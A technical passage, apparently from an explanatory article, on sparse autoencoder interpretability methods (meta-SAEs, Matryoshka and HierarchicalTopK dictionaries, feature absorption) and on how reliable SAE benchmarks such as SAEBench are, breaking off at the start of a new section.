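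It also means a researcher who already has a narrow dictionary may not need a meta-SAE. In the 3,072-latent dictionary, the five latents closest to the Einstein latent represent economics, maths or physics; science and scientists; prominent figures; Germany; and astronomical terms. One of the post's co-authors expected many of the results to look similar if researchers expressed the wide dictionary's latents directly as sparse sums of the narrow dictionary's latents. The advantage of the meta-SAE is mostly that it takes little compute to train, because it trains on thousands of directions instead of hundreds of millions of tokens.

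However, the two methods organise the wide dictionary differently. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues linked two latents if they shared a meta-latent, and separately if both resembled the same latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary. With equal numbers of links, only about 29% coincided. A reader of the post suggested that one reason for such differences is that an ordinary SAE is trained on common concepts more often than rare ones, whereas a meta-SAE is trained on each latent equally often, however rarely it fires. If so, a meta-SAE should be finer for rare concepts and coarser for common ones.

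### Editing the parts

If meta-latents are parts that the network uses, changing one should alter one property of a concept and leave the others alone. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's knowledge of cities. Replacing the large dictionary's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent changed everything at once, so the model favoured France as Tokyo's country, French as its language, Europe as its continent and the euro as its currency.

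The Tokyo latent has four active meta-latents and the Paris latent has five. The researchers removed the Tokyo meta-latents for city references, names starting with T and references to Japan, and added the Paris meta-latent for features of Romance languages. The model then favoured French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia, a result that swapping whole latents could not produce.

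The edit was less clean than those answers suggest. It reduced the probability of "Japan" from roughly 300 times that of "France" to less than three times. The researchers found the working edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and they could not edit some combinations of properties at all. One successful edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for words containing "us", which they could not explain satisfactorily. They tested only three cities and did not measure side effects on the rest of the model's behaviour. The experiment shows that the decomposition can help control the model, but it is weak evidence that the network itself represents a city as a sum of these parts.

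### Does decomposable mean not atomic?

The conclusion that latents are not atomic depends partly on what the meta-SAE leaves out. The "Elephant" latent that has absorbed "starts with E" is an equal mix of $w_1$ (words starting with E) and $w_2$ (elephants). Many other latents for E-words contain $w_1$, so a meta-SAE is likely to learn it. Only this latent contains $w_2$, so $w_2$ gets no meta-latent. The meta-SAE then explains the half of the latent that represents words starting with E, but not the half that represents elephants.

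"Blue square" consists entirely of the more general features "blue" and "square". The "Elephant" latent also decomposes, but into a general feature and an indivisible one of its own. Almost 45% of the variance is unexplained, so many GPT-2 latents could be like "Elephant", though we can't tell how many from an average, and imperfect training would also leave some variance unexplained. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the Einstein latent is more than the sum of its meta-latents. The remainder may be unique to Einstein, or it may decompose further.

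The part that the meta-SAE does explain need not consist of real features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, although a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. When some features were far rarer than others, which is more realistic, BatchTopK explained about 71% of the variance and still recovered fewer than a tenth of the features. These were ordinary SAEs with a harder problem than the meta-SAE's. They had 32 latents per dimension and about 20 active, whereas the meta-SAE has three per dimension and about four active. Still, the result shows that an explained variance of 55% does not by itself establish that the meta-latents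 are the right parts.

A reader of the 2024 post objected more generally that even an ideal dictionary might be compressible if a smaller one could save space by discarding rare properties. A co-author replied that the features of an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but added that such a dictionary might be neither possible nor desirable. The disagreement is about what "atomic" means. If atomic features must have unrelated directions, the meta-SAE shows that these latents are not atomic. But a network might represent Einstein and Edison as separate, indivisible features and still give them similar directions because it treats them similarly. A meta-SAE would then find a shared direction that is not a part of either feature.

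Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues relate this question to a distinction in the philosophy of concepts. On the containment model, a complex concept has other concepts as parts. On the inferential model, it is only related to them, so that thinking of Einstein inclines a person to think of physics. Meta-SAEs fit naturally with the containment model, but if the inferential model is right, latents may form a web of relations rather than a strict hierarchy.

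The meta-latents are not final units either. A meta-SAE has its own width and sparsity, and the same pressure that makes an SAE combine features could make a meta-SAE combine parts. Its training data also depend on which latents the first SAE learned, and Paulo and Belrose found that those can change with the random seed. EleutherAI takes the success of meta-SAEs as a sign that SAE features "can be somewhat arbitrary". That conclusion is safer than claiming that the network really uses the meta-latents. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues claim only that meta-latents are plausibly more atomic than SAE latents, and would not be surprised if they were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

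Even so, a meta-SAE is useful for measuring how much a dictionary's latents have in common, and Bussmann and colleagues later used it to compare Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary SAEs.

### Penalising latents that decompose

In these experiments, the first SAE is fully trained before the meta-SAE is trained on it. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) instead trains both together and penalises the first SAE for latents that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. The penalty is meant to stop one latent from blending several concepts. This matters for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by turning a latent up or down, because adjusting a blended latent would also cause unwanted changes. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

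The penalty for latent $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat{d}_i$ is again the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the decoder direction $d_i$. (Here $\sigma^2$ is a number that the researcher chooses, unrelated to the function $\sigma$ in the encoder.) The penalty is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and falls as the error grows. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and directions of length 1, a latent that the meta-SAE cannot rebuild at all has a penalty of about 0.37. The primary SAE minimises its usual loss plus the average penalty over its $n$ latents, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_2$:

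$$L_{primary} = L_{SAE} + \lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Training alternates between the two SAEs. The primary SAE trains on activations for ten steps while the meta-SAE stays fixed, and the penalty pushes each decoder direction away from the meta-SAE's current reconstruction of it. The meta-SAE then trains for five steps to reconstruct the updated directions. This cycle repeats, so the penalty keeps pushing the primary SAE's directions away from the shared structure the meta-SAE has most recently learned.

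Levinson's main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 Large and 100 million tokens of web text, with 20,480 latents in the primary SAE and 1,800 meta-latents. One measure of success was how often pairs of latents fired together beyond chance. Levinson computed the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, for each of about 209 million pairs and averaged the absolute values. The table gives the change in this average, followed by the change in squared error, relative to an SAE trained alone.

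| Penalty weight $\lambda_2$ | $\sigma^2 = 0.3$ | $\sigma^2 = 1$ | $\sigma^2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9%, +2.0% | −3.8%, +3.5% | −3.5%, +1.8% |
| 0.3 | −1.5%, +5.5% | −7.5%, +9.3% | −4.4%, +5.7% |
| 1.0 | +3.8%, +13.1% | +2.8%, +19.6% | +2.6%, +13.5% |

The best setting reduced co-occurrence by 7.5% and raised the squared error by 9.3%. At the strongest penalty, co-occurrence rose and the error grew by up to a fifth. The paper's table contradicts its claim that the effect increases steadily with the penalty weight. Levinson attributes the failure to a strong penalty forcing directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

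The 7.5% is also a generous estimate. Levinson selected the setting mainly for its low co-occurrence, so the figure is the best of nine. The baseline matters even more, because the SAE trained alone had an average of 0.00227, while four other SAEs trained alone averaged about 0.00215. The jointly trained SAE averaged about 0.00210, only around 2% below those four. Levinson cites those four as evidence that random variation between runs is small, but the main baseline lies well outside their range.

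The other measure was a fuzzing score, a form of automated interpretability scoring. A language model reads a description of a latent and tries to distinguish a real example of its activity from one in which the most active tokens have been replaced with random ones. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Levinson paired latents in the two dictionaries by the similarity of their directions. The mean score was 7.6% higher with joint training (0.248 versus 0.230), but the jointly trained latent scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs. So the typical latent was hardly easier to describe, and the average gain must come mostly from larger improvements in some pairs.

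The penalty can separate the meanings of a word. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", whereas the jointly trained SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". Both senses are easy to recognise, but the new latents scored 0.681 and 0.174, compared with 0.727 for the original, so neither was easier to describe by this measure. Levinson found such cases by looking for latents that had split. Since both dictionaries have the same width, splitting "too" took up space that other concepts could have used, and the examples don't show which concepts were displaced.

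Levinson also tried the method on Gemma 2 9B, a larger Google model, but calls those results only directional because the SAEs had not finished training. The effects on co-occurrence were small and mixed. The setting that worked best on GPT-2 Large raised the fuzzing score by 8.6%. Levinson tested only one layer in each model and did not vary the width of the meta-SAE, though that width determines which latents count as easy to rebuild.

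When a meta-SAE is applied to a finished dictionary, it describes the features at two scales and keeps both, so a user can keep the Einstein latent and also see its connections to science and Germany. Using the meta-SAE as a penalty instead pushes training towards indivisible latents, which favours one scale over the other. Levinson concedes that Einstein may still be a good use of a dictionary entry, but the penalty can't distinguish a useful combination from a harmful one.

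## How does a Matryoshka autoencoder hold coarse and fine features in one dictionary?

A Matryoshka SAE learns coarse and fine features together, whereas a meta-SAE finds the coarse ones only after training, inside latents that have already combined them. The first latents in a Matryoshka dictionary must reconstruct the input without the later ones, so a punctuation latent near the front has to represent commas even when there is a comma latent further back.

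### Earlier nested representations

The idea of training the first units of a representation to work without the rest is older than SAEs. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (Rippel, Gelbart and Adams, 2014) trained autoencoders by drawing a random cut-off $b$ at each step and dropping every unit after the $b$-th. This always keeps the first unit and keeps each later unit less often than the one before, so training puts the most useful information in the earliest units.

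They proved that random cut-offs remove an ambiguity in a simple kind of autoencoder, one with a linear decoder and no more units than the data have dimensions. Ordinarily, infinitely many different sets of units reach the same lowest error. If the directions must also be perpendicular and of length 1, random cut-offs leave only one best solution. It is the one from principal component analysis, which lists the directions along which the data vary most, in order. A canonical set would need this uniqueness, but the proof doesn't cover SAEs, which usually have far more latents than dimensions and use only a few at a time.

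Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, replaced the random cut-offs with a few fixed ones and introduced the name. They wanted to save computation rather than interpret the network. The image classifier ResNet-50 turns each picture into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and searching through vectors that long takes a lot of computation. They trained it to classify each picture from the first 8 numbers alone, from the first 16, from the first 32, and so on up to all 2,048. Each of the nine lengths had its own loss, and the losses had equal weight. Every shortened vector was at least as accurate as one trained separately at that length. By using more numbers only for the pictures that needed them, they matched the 76.3% accuracy of a 512-number vector with about 37 numbers on average.

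In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima and a group led by Bart Bussmann independently applied the idea to SAEs in posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Nabeshima and Bussmann then became joint first authors of the 2025 Matryoshka paper. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) list both posts as concurrent work, but their "Matryoshka SAE" nests by the number of active latents instead of by width.

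### The loss and one training step

The loss that Bussmann and colleagues use is a sum of reconstruction errors, one for each nested level:

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \left\| x - \left( W^{dec}_{1:m} f_{1:m}(x) + b^{dec} \right) \right\|^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

Here $M$ is the set of cut-offs, and the subscript $1{:}m$ means that only the first $m$ latents contribute. The last term is the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. If $M$ contains only the full width, the formula is the loss of an ordinary SAE. Bussmann and colleagues used cut-offs of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 for their main dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B.

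A training step begins with a batch of 2,048 activation vectors. The encoder, which all the levels share, computes 65,536 latent activations for each vector. BatchTopK then keeps the largest activations across the whole batch and sets the others to zero. If the target is 40 active latents per token, it keeps 81,920. Up to this point, the step is the same as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

The decoder then builds the reconstruction in stages. It starts from the bias vector and adds the contributions of the first 2,048 latents. The squared distance between this partial reconstruction and the true activation vector is the first error. The decoder then adds the contributions of the next 4,096 latents, which gives the second error, and continues until all the latents have contributed. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the five errors plus the auxiliary term. All five levels share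 one encoding and one decoder, but using five levels still lengthened training by about half.

A latent in the first group affects all five errors, while a latent in the last group affects only one, so the total error is lower when widely useful directions come first. Bussmann and colleagues also trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, an average of 32 of which were active per token. The first 2,304 latents, a sixteenth of the dictionary, accounted for 22 of those 32.

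The levels share latents, unlike the separate dictionaries that stitching compares. A punctuation latent at the innermost level has the same encoder row and direction in the full dictionary, so nobody has to match it with a counterpart. However, the loss doesn't specify which later latents are its children, so a user who wants a feature family still has to find the links, for example by checking which latents fire together.

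Because all levels share one selection, they also have no separate sparsity budgets. During training, strong activations in the outer groups can push weak inner ones out of the batch's selection. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so whether an inner latent fires no longer depends on the others. A user can then discard the later latents and keep an inner level as a small dictionary.

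The standard auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the full dictionary misses. But a dead latent among the first 128 belongs to a level that misses far more, so the full dictionary's error is a poor training target for it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data, therefore computes a separate auxiliary loss for each level, which improved the results, especially at low L0.

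According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the large public SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 use a Matryoshka loss. They cover Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their activation function is JumpReLU, in which each latent learns its own firing threshold, so nesting does not depend on BatchTopK.

### Why absorption stops paying

The following example, which is not from any of the papers and uses illustrative numbers, shows how an inner level changes which dictionary has the lowest loss. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors that give the directions of a parent feature and a child feature. The input is $p$ with probability 0.8 and $p + c$ with probability 0.2, so the child never occurs without the parent. Each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss.

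Two different dictionaries, each with two latents, can reconstruct every input exactly. The true pair has one latent for $p$ and one for $c$, and both fire on $p + c$. In the absorbed pair, the first latent has direction $p$ but does not fire on $p + c$. Only the second latent, which has direction $p + c$, fires on that input. The true pair has 1.2 active latents on average and a loss of 0.12, while the absorbed pair has one active latent and a loss of 0.10. An ordinary SAE therefore achieves a lower loss with absorption, as Chanin and colleagues also prove for an L1 penalty.

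We can now add an inner level that contains only the first latent, with the same penalty for activity. On $p + c$, the true pair's first latent still reconstructs $p$ and misses only $c$, so the squared error is 1. The absorbed pair's first latent is inactive and misses both directions, so the squared error is 2.

| | True pair | Absorbed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary, squared error | 0 | 0 |
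| Full dictionary, charge for active latents | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Inner level, squared error | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Inner level, charge for active latents | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The true pair now wins clearly. More generally, suppose the child occurs with probability $q$ and each active latent costs $s$. Absorption saves $qs$ in the full dictionary and loses $q(1 - s)$ at the inner level, so the true pair is better by

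$$q(1 - 2s)$$

This is positive whenever $s$ is below one half, however rare the child is. But when the child is rare, the advantage is small, and training might not pick it up.

Unlike in an ordinary SAE, the order of the latents now matters too. If the latent for $c$ came first in the true pair, the inner level would miss $p$ on every input and the total would rise to 1.14.

The protection depends on a cut-off falling between the parent and the child. If the inner level had room for both latents, each pair would have the same loss at both levels. The totals would be 0.24 for the true pair and 0.20 for the absorbed pair, so training would again favor absorption. The researcher therefore has to choose the cut-offs carefully, but without knowing the hierarchy.

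The comparison also depends on the sparsity limit. BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents per input instead of penalizing each one. With a limit of 1.2, the true pair can use both latents on $p + c$, and its errors at the two levels add up to 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the absorbed pair. With a limit of 1, the true pair has to leave out $c$ even in the full dictionary, which raises its total error to 0.4, the same as the absorbed pair's.

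Neither dictionary is the best possible one, because tilting the inner latent slightly towards its child can reduce the inner latent's error further. Real features are also less tidy than these. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, absorption occurred even when the features co-occurred imperfectly. When the features' strengths varied, the general latent sometimes fired weakly, rather than not at all, when both features were present.

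### Several children at once

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the loss when a parent and several of its children are present at the same time. It uses "absorption" in a different sense, to mean that a dictionary keeps only the parent's direction and drops the children. Its result is therefore about lost detail, not about a general latent failing to fire on some of the inputs it should cover.

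In their model, each child's direction is the parent direction plus a private direction of length $\alpha$, and $k$ children are active on an input. Giving each child its own latent reconstructs the input exactly but takes $k$ latents. Using only the parent takes one latent and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, dropping the children becomes cheaper once $\lambda$ exceeds

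$$\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

If the innermost level of a Matryoshka SAE has fixed one latent on the parent direction, each private direction needs its own latent. That latent removes a squared error of $\alpha^2$, so it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$. With two children present, this is half the previous limit. By this argument, a dictionary that secures its general latent loses specific detail at a lower sparsity penalty. Zhang and colleagues report the same downward shift in simulations. They present the argument as a heuristic, and it assumes that the inner latent already matches the parent, which is what nesting is supposed to achieve.

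### The toy tree

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known hierarchy. They arranged 20 features in a tree, gave each a direction in a 20-dimensional space, and let each feature occur only when its parent was present. Each input was the sum of the directions of the features present. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents, for 40,000 steps.

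In this experiment, the Matryoshka SAE's levels changed with each batch. The researchers used ten cut-offs per batch. One was always the full width, so that the last latents were trained at every step. They drew the others from a truncated Pareto distribution, which produces short prefixes much more often than long ones. Over many batches, cut-offs fall between any two neighbouring latents, so every parent is sometimes trained without its children. As in the worked example, each level had its own reconstruction error and L1 penalty.

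In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired, and the children's directions contained much of the parent's direction. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing regardless of which children were present. Its latents matched the true features closely, apart from slight mixing between related ones.

The ordinary SAE failed on the same data with the same number of latents, so the nested loss removes a cause of absorption. But the test favoured nesting. The number of latents equalled the number of features, and the researchers adjusted the penalty to reach the true average number of active features, about 1.23 per input. Nobody knows either number for a language model. The task also did not require superposition, which is the reason for using SAEs, because 20 dimensions are enough to give 20 features perpendicular directions.

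Bussmann and colleagues found a similar result in one hand-picked case from a language model. In another SAE trained on the TinyStories model, the latent for female words did not fire on "Lily" because "Lily" had its own latent. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents, and its latent for female words did fire on "Lily", even though it also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

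For Gemma-2-2B they switched to fixed cut-offs, which gave slightly better scores, and there too nesting greatly reduced absorption, at some cost in reconstruction.

### Should the outer levels influence the inner ones?

Since each reconstruction includes the ones before it, errors at the outer levels also change the inner latents during training. An inner latent is therefore a compromise between reconstructing well with few other latents and serving as a good base for thousands of later ones. This could do harm if the outer levels pull general latents away from the concepts they would otherwise capture.

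Bussmann and colleagues tested a variant that blocks this influence. Before adding a new group of latents, training treats the reconstruction so far as fixed, so the new error can change only the new group. The first group learns to reconstruct the input, the next learns to reconstruct what the first missed, and so on. The groups remain connected through BatchTopK, which still selects active latents from all of them together.

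They compared this stop-gradient variant with the standard version on Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 latents and 200 million tokens. The variant had less absorption at low L0, but the language model predicted text less accurately from its reconstructions, and small sets of its latents were less useful for classifying texts. It also did worse on spurious correlation removal, a test in which researchers switch off latents to stop a classifier relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. They did not pursue the variant, though they thought better metrics might reveal benefits.

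The result suggests that training the levels together contributes to the standard version's usefulness. It also means that the outer levels shape the inner level of a Matryoshka SAE, so it differs from a small dictionary trained alone. A researcher who changes the width of the full dictionary may therefore also change the coarse features.

### Nesting by the number of active latents

The scale of a dictionary depends on L0 as well as width, and two other methods nest along that dimension. They keep the whole dictionary available at every level and vary how many latents can contribute. If $\hat{x}_k$ is the reconstruction from the $k$ latents that fire most strongly on an input, both methods minimise a loss of the form

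$$L(x) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k \|x - \hat{x}_k\|^2$$

but they differ in the values of $k$ and the weights $\alpha_k$.

Zaigrajew and colleagues developed their version, MSAE, for CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and captions in one shared space. They double $k$ from each level to the next until it reaches the dictionary size. One variant weights all levels equally, and the other gives more weight to small $k$. At inference, users can limit the number of active latents to any value or leave it unrestricted.

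Two variants of the Matryoshka SAE (MSAE) reconstructed CLIP embeddings of 768 numbers using dictionaries of 6,144 latents, with no limit on how many could be active. The variant with more weight on small $k$ left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, and the equally weighted one left 0.2%. A TopK SAE left 17.2% unexplained with $K = 64$ and 1.1% with $K = 256$. But the first MSAE variant was much less sparse. About 1,050 of its latents (17%) were active, more than there are numbers in the embedding, which makes its near-perfect reconstruction much less impressive. A fairer comparison used MSAEs with only two levels, $k = 128$ and $k = 256$. They were about as sparse as a TopK SAE trained at $K = 128$ and reconstructed the embeddings about as well as one trained at $K = 256$.

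Zaigrajew and colleagues tested for hierarchy by reconstructing each embedding from its strongest latents and gradually adding weaker ones. TopK SAEs trained with $K = 32$ or 64 stopped improving soon after $K$ latents, while MSAEs continued to improve. With very few latents, the MSAEs were slightly worse than the TopK SAE trained with $K = 32$. The test shows that one dictionary can work at many levels of sparsity, but not that the strongest latents represent general concepts and the weaker ones refine them.

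Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues introduced HierarchicalTopK, a closely related method for language models, in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025). The method averages the error over every $k$ from 1 to a maximum $K$. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with $K = 128$ and a billion tokens of web text. At each sparsity they tested up to 128, this one dictionary reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately with $K$ at 32, 64 and 128.

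Calculating 128 errors for each input adds little computation because the reconstructions form a running total, as they do with nested widths. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for an ordinary TopK SAE with equally optimised code. Using only every eighth value of $k$ worked just as well, but using only every 64th made reconstruction noticeably worse below 128 active latents.

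The HierarchicalTopK dictionary also adapted better when fewer latents could be active than in training. Balagansky and colleagues trained SAEs with $K = 128$ and then allowed only 64 or 32 active latents. Many latents in the ordinary SAEs then almost never fired, because they had only served as weak additions to stronger ones. HierarchicalTopK kept significantly more latents in use. Its automated interpretability score was also almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32, whereas ordinary SAEs trained at 128 scored lower than those trained at 32. The experiments covered only one language model and used no human judges.

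### Two different orderings

A Matryoshka SAE with nested widths assigns each latent to a fixed level. The punctuation latent belongs to the inner level for every text, so a user can look through that level to find the coarse features. Five fixed cut-offs sort the latents into five ordered groups, but latents within a group have no order. Rippel and colleagues likewise note that their method does not order units that no cut-off ever separates.

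MSAE and HierarchicalTopK rank latents separately for each input, by how strongly they fire. A latent for smiles might rank first on a portrait and fiftieth on a street scene. Latents therefore have no fixed level, and the dictionary has no fixed set of coarse latents to inspect. These methods do let the user choose L0 after training.

The two kinds of nesting can also have opposite effects on absorption. In the example with $p$ and $c$, suppose one level allows one active latent and the other allows two. On $p + c$, the true pair has a squared error of 1 when only one latent can be active, while the absorbed pair has no error at either level, so the absorbed pair has the lower loss. With the coloured shapes, the six simple latents and the nine combined ones had equal losses when exactly two active latents were allowed. Adding a level with one active latent gives the combined latents, such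 as "blue square", the lower loss. An inner level of six latents, with two still allowed to be active, would instead favour the simple ones, because they can reconstruct all nine shapes and no six of the combined latents can.

The statistics of the trained dictionary fit this reasoning. Balagansky and colleagues found that HierarchicalTopK latents tend to fire more rarely than those of ordinary SAEs, and that more of them fire strongly. They attribute the rarer firing to the requirement that a single latent should reconstruct the input as well as possible. We would expect rare, strong latents if many of them stand for specific combinations, but this isn't proof, since the researchers did not measure absorption or composition.

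## Do nested dictionaries give better features when measured?

On artificial data, nesting stopped specific latents from absorbing general ones. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so for language models Bussmann and colleagues used indirect tests of the qualities a good dictionary should have. Compared with other designs, their nested dictionaries did much better on some tests, slightly worse on reconstruction, and about the same on board-game models.

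### The main experiment

Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens from The Pile. Each had 65,536 latents in five nested levels. The SAEs differed only in L0 (20, 40, 80, 160 or 320).

The comparison dictionaries came from *SAEBench* and covered six designs: the original ReLU SAE with its L1 penalty; TopK; BatchTopK; JumpReLU; Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly; and P-Annealing SAEs, whose sparsity penalty changes shape during training. The Matryoshka SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order, with the same settings. BatchTopK is the closest comparison because it lacks only the nested loss.

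| At an L0 of 40 | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

Nesting lengthens training by about half and makes reconstruction somewhat worse, as one would expect from a method that discourages absorption. But when Bussmann and colleagues replaced the real activations with reconstructions, the language model predicted text about as well with Matryoshka SAEs as with the other designs, at least at higher L0. They suggest that the nested latents capture more of what the model uses, even though they capture less of the activations overall. In *SAEBench*, however, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven designs on text prediction when L0 was below 100.

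### Absorption and splitting

To test for absorption, researchers first train a probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples to find the direction in the model's activations that best separates, say, words starting with S from other words. They then identify the latent that corresponds to this direction. A word starting with S counts as absorbed if that latent fails to fire on it and a latent specific to the word supplies the first-letter direction instead. The version in *SAEBench* also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb the feature.

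The splitting test uses the same letters and counts how many latents a first-letter classifier needs before adding more no longer helps much. A count above one is not always a defect, because a dictionary may have separate latents for "l" and "L".

The fall in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is the strongest result in favour of nesting, and it fits the mechanism in the toy example. But the test covers only first-letter features, which are likely to favour nesting. Nearly every word has a first letter, so these features are common enough to appear in the innermost level, where the nested loss best protects them from absorption. A rarer general concept might first appear in an outer level together with its own special cases. No cut-off would then separate them, and a first-letter test would not detect the problem.

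### Probing, removing and describing concepts

Sparse probing measures whether a single latent can predict a labelled concept. Bussmann and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, computer code and news. For each task they averaged each latent's activity over each text, picked the most relevant latent, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 and beat all other designs at low L0. However, the scores in *SAEBench* fall within a narrow range, and the highest came from ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200.

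Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data, for example with only female nurses. Researchers then switch off latents for a misleading cue, such as gender. If a few latents contain gender and little else, switching them off should raise the classifier's accuracy on professions. *SAEBench* focuses on results from switching off 20 latents, because a person could inspect that many by hand.

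Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes. The researchers train one classifier per class, switch off the latents most relevant to one class, and compare the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others. A high score means different classes depend on different latents.

Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat all six other designs on both SCR and TPP. In *SAEBench* they also came first on RAVEL, which resembles the earlier experiment with Tokyo and Paris. RAVEL learns which latent values to copy from one city to another so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

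Matryoshka dictionaries stood out less in the automated interpretability test, in which GPT-4o-mini described 1,000 latents from each dictionary and then predicted when they would fire. Their latents scored about the same as BatchTopK latents and higher than those of several other designs. This test samples latents regardless of what they represent, while all the other tests look for particular concepts. So nesting doesn't seem to make a typical latent easier to describe, but it helps by giving certain concepts their own latents.

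Researchers chose those concepts in advance. If each of the 26 letters and 35 probing tasks had its own latent, the two tests would examine 61 of the 65,536 latents, or less than 0.1%. *SAEBench* acknowledges that its supervised tests cover a small fraction of each dictionary. Most of the concepts are also broad and familiar, such as a text's language or whether a review is positive, so a method that preserves broad concepts should do well on them. The scores therefore show that nested dictionaries better preserve concepts at the scale these researchers looked for, but not that the model works at that scale.

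### How far can the tests be trusted?

*SAEBench* ranks Matryoshka SAEs first on five of its eight measures when L0 is between 40 and 200, but they often don't rank first at higher L0. This is not an independent replication, because Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both *SAEBench* and the Matryoshka SAE paper, and the two papers use the same evaluations and comparison dictionaries.

Chanin (2026) audited most of the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chanin is also an author of *SAEBench* and led the work that discovered absorption. In one part of the audit, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma-2-2B dictionary, changing only the random seed. The results show how far apart two dictionaries' scores must be, with one run each, before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

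| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Noise alone probably doesn't explain the SCR result. *SAEBench* reports leads of 30–40% for nested dictionaries on measures including SCR. Even 30% of 0.174 is about 0.05, which is above the threshold.

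A more serious concern is that SCR may not measure quality at all. Chanin tested it on artificial data with known features, which makes it possible to build a perfect dictionary. The perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Dictionaries that matched the true features better tended to score higher when 10 latents were switched off (a rank correlation of 0.65) but lower when 50 were switched off (−0.31). The usual setting of 20 lies between the two.

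TPP did no better. With 10 latents switched off, its scores had essentially no correlation with how well a dictionary's directions matched the true features. With 50 or more switched off, the scores on Gemma-2-2B fell as training went on, although training should improve an SAE. Chanin advises against using either test, which makes two of the clearest results in favor of nesting much weaker evidence.

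The RAVEL result is more reliable, since its main score hardly varied between runs, but Chanin could not check it against known features because RAVEL needs a real language model. The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable test overall. Chanin did not audit the absorption test because it is meant to diagnose one specific failure, not to measure general quality. Still, the gap of 0.44 between Matryoshka and BatchTopK on that test is about five times the largest noise threshold for any test in the table, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

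### From 4,000 to 65,000 latents

Wider dictionaries usually isolate concepts less well, a problem nesting is meant to solve. Bussmann and colleagues therefore compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging scores over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160. As the dictionaries grew, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level on almost every measure, while the other designs often got worse.

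*SAEBench* reports similar results. As width increased, absorption rose for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores also fell with width for most designs, but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs.

Feature splitting and absorption are more likely causes of the decline on SCR than the number of latents switched off. Switching off 20 latents removes a smaller share of a wide dictionary than of a narrow one, but the other designs still declined when the researchers varied that number. The doubts about SCR apply here as well. The absorption trend matters more because it suggests that a researcher can add specific latents to a nested dictionary without losing the general ones, at least when the general ones represent first letters.

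All the dictionaries were trained on the same amount of text, so the wider ones used more computation. The comparison shows the effect of widening a dictionary, but not which width works best for a fixed amount of computation.

### The inner levels used alone

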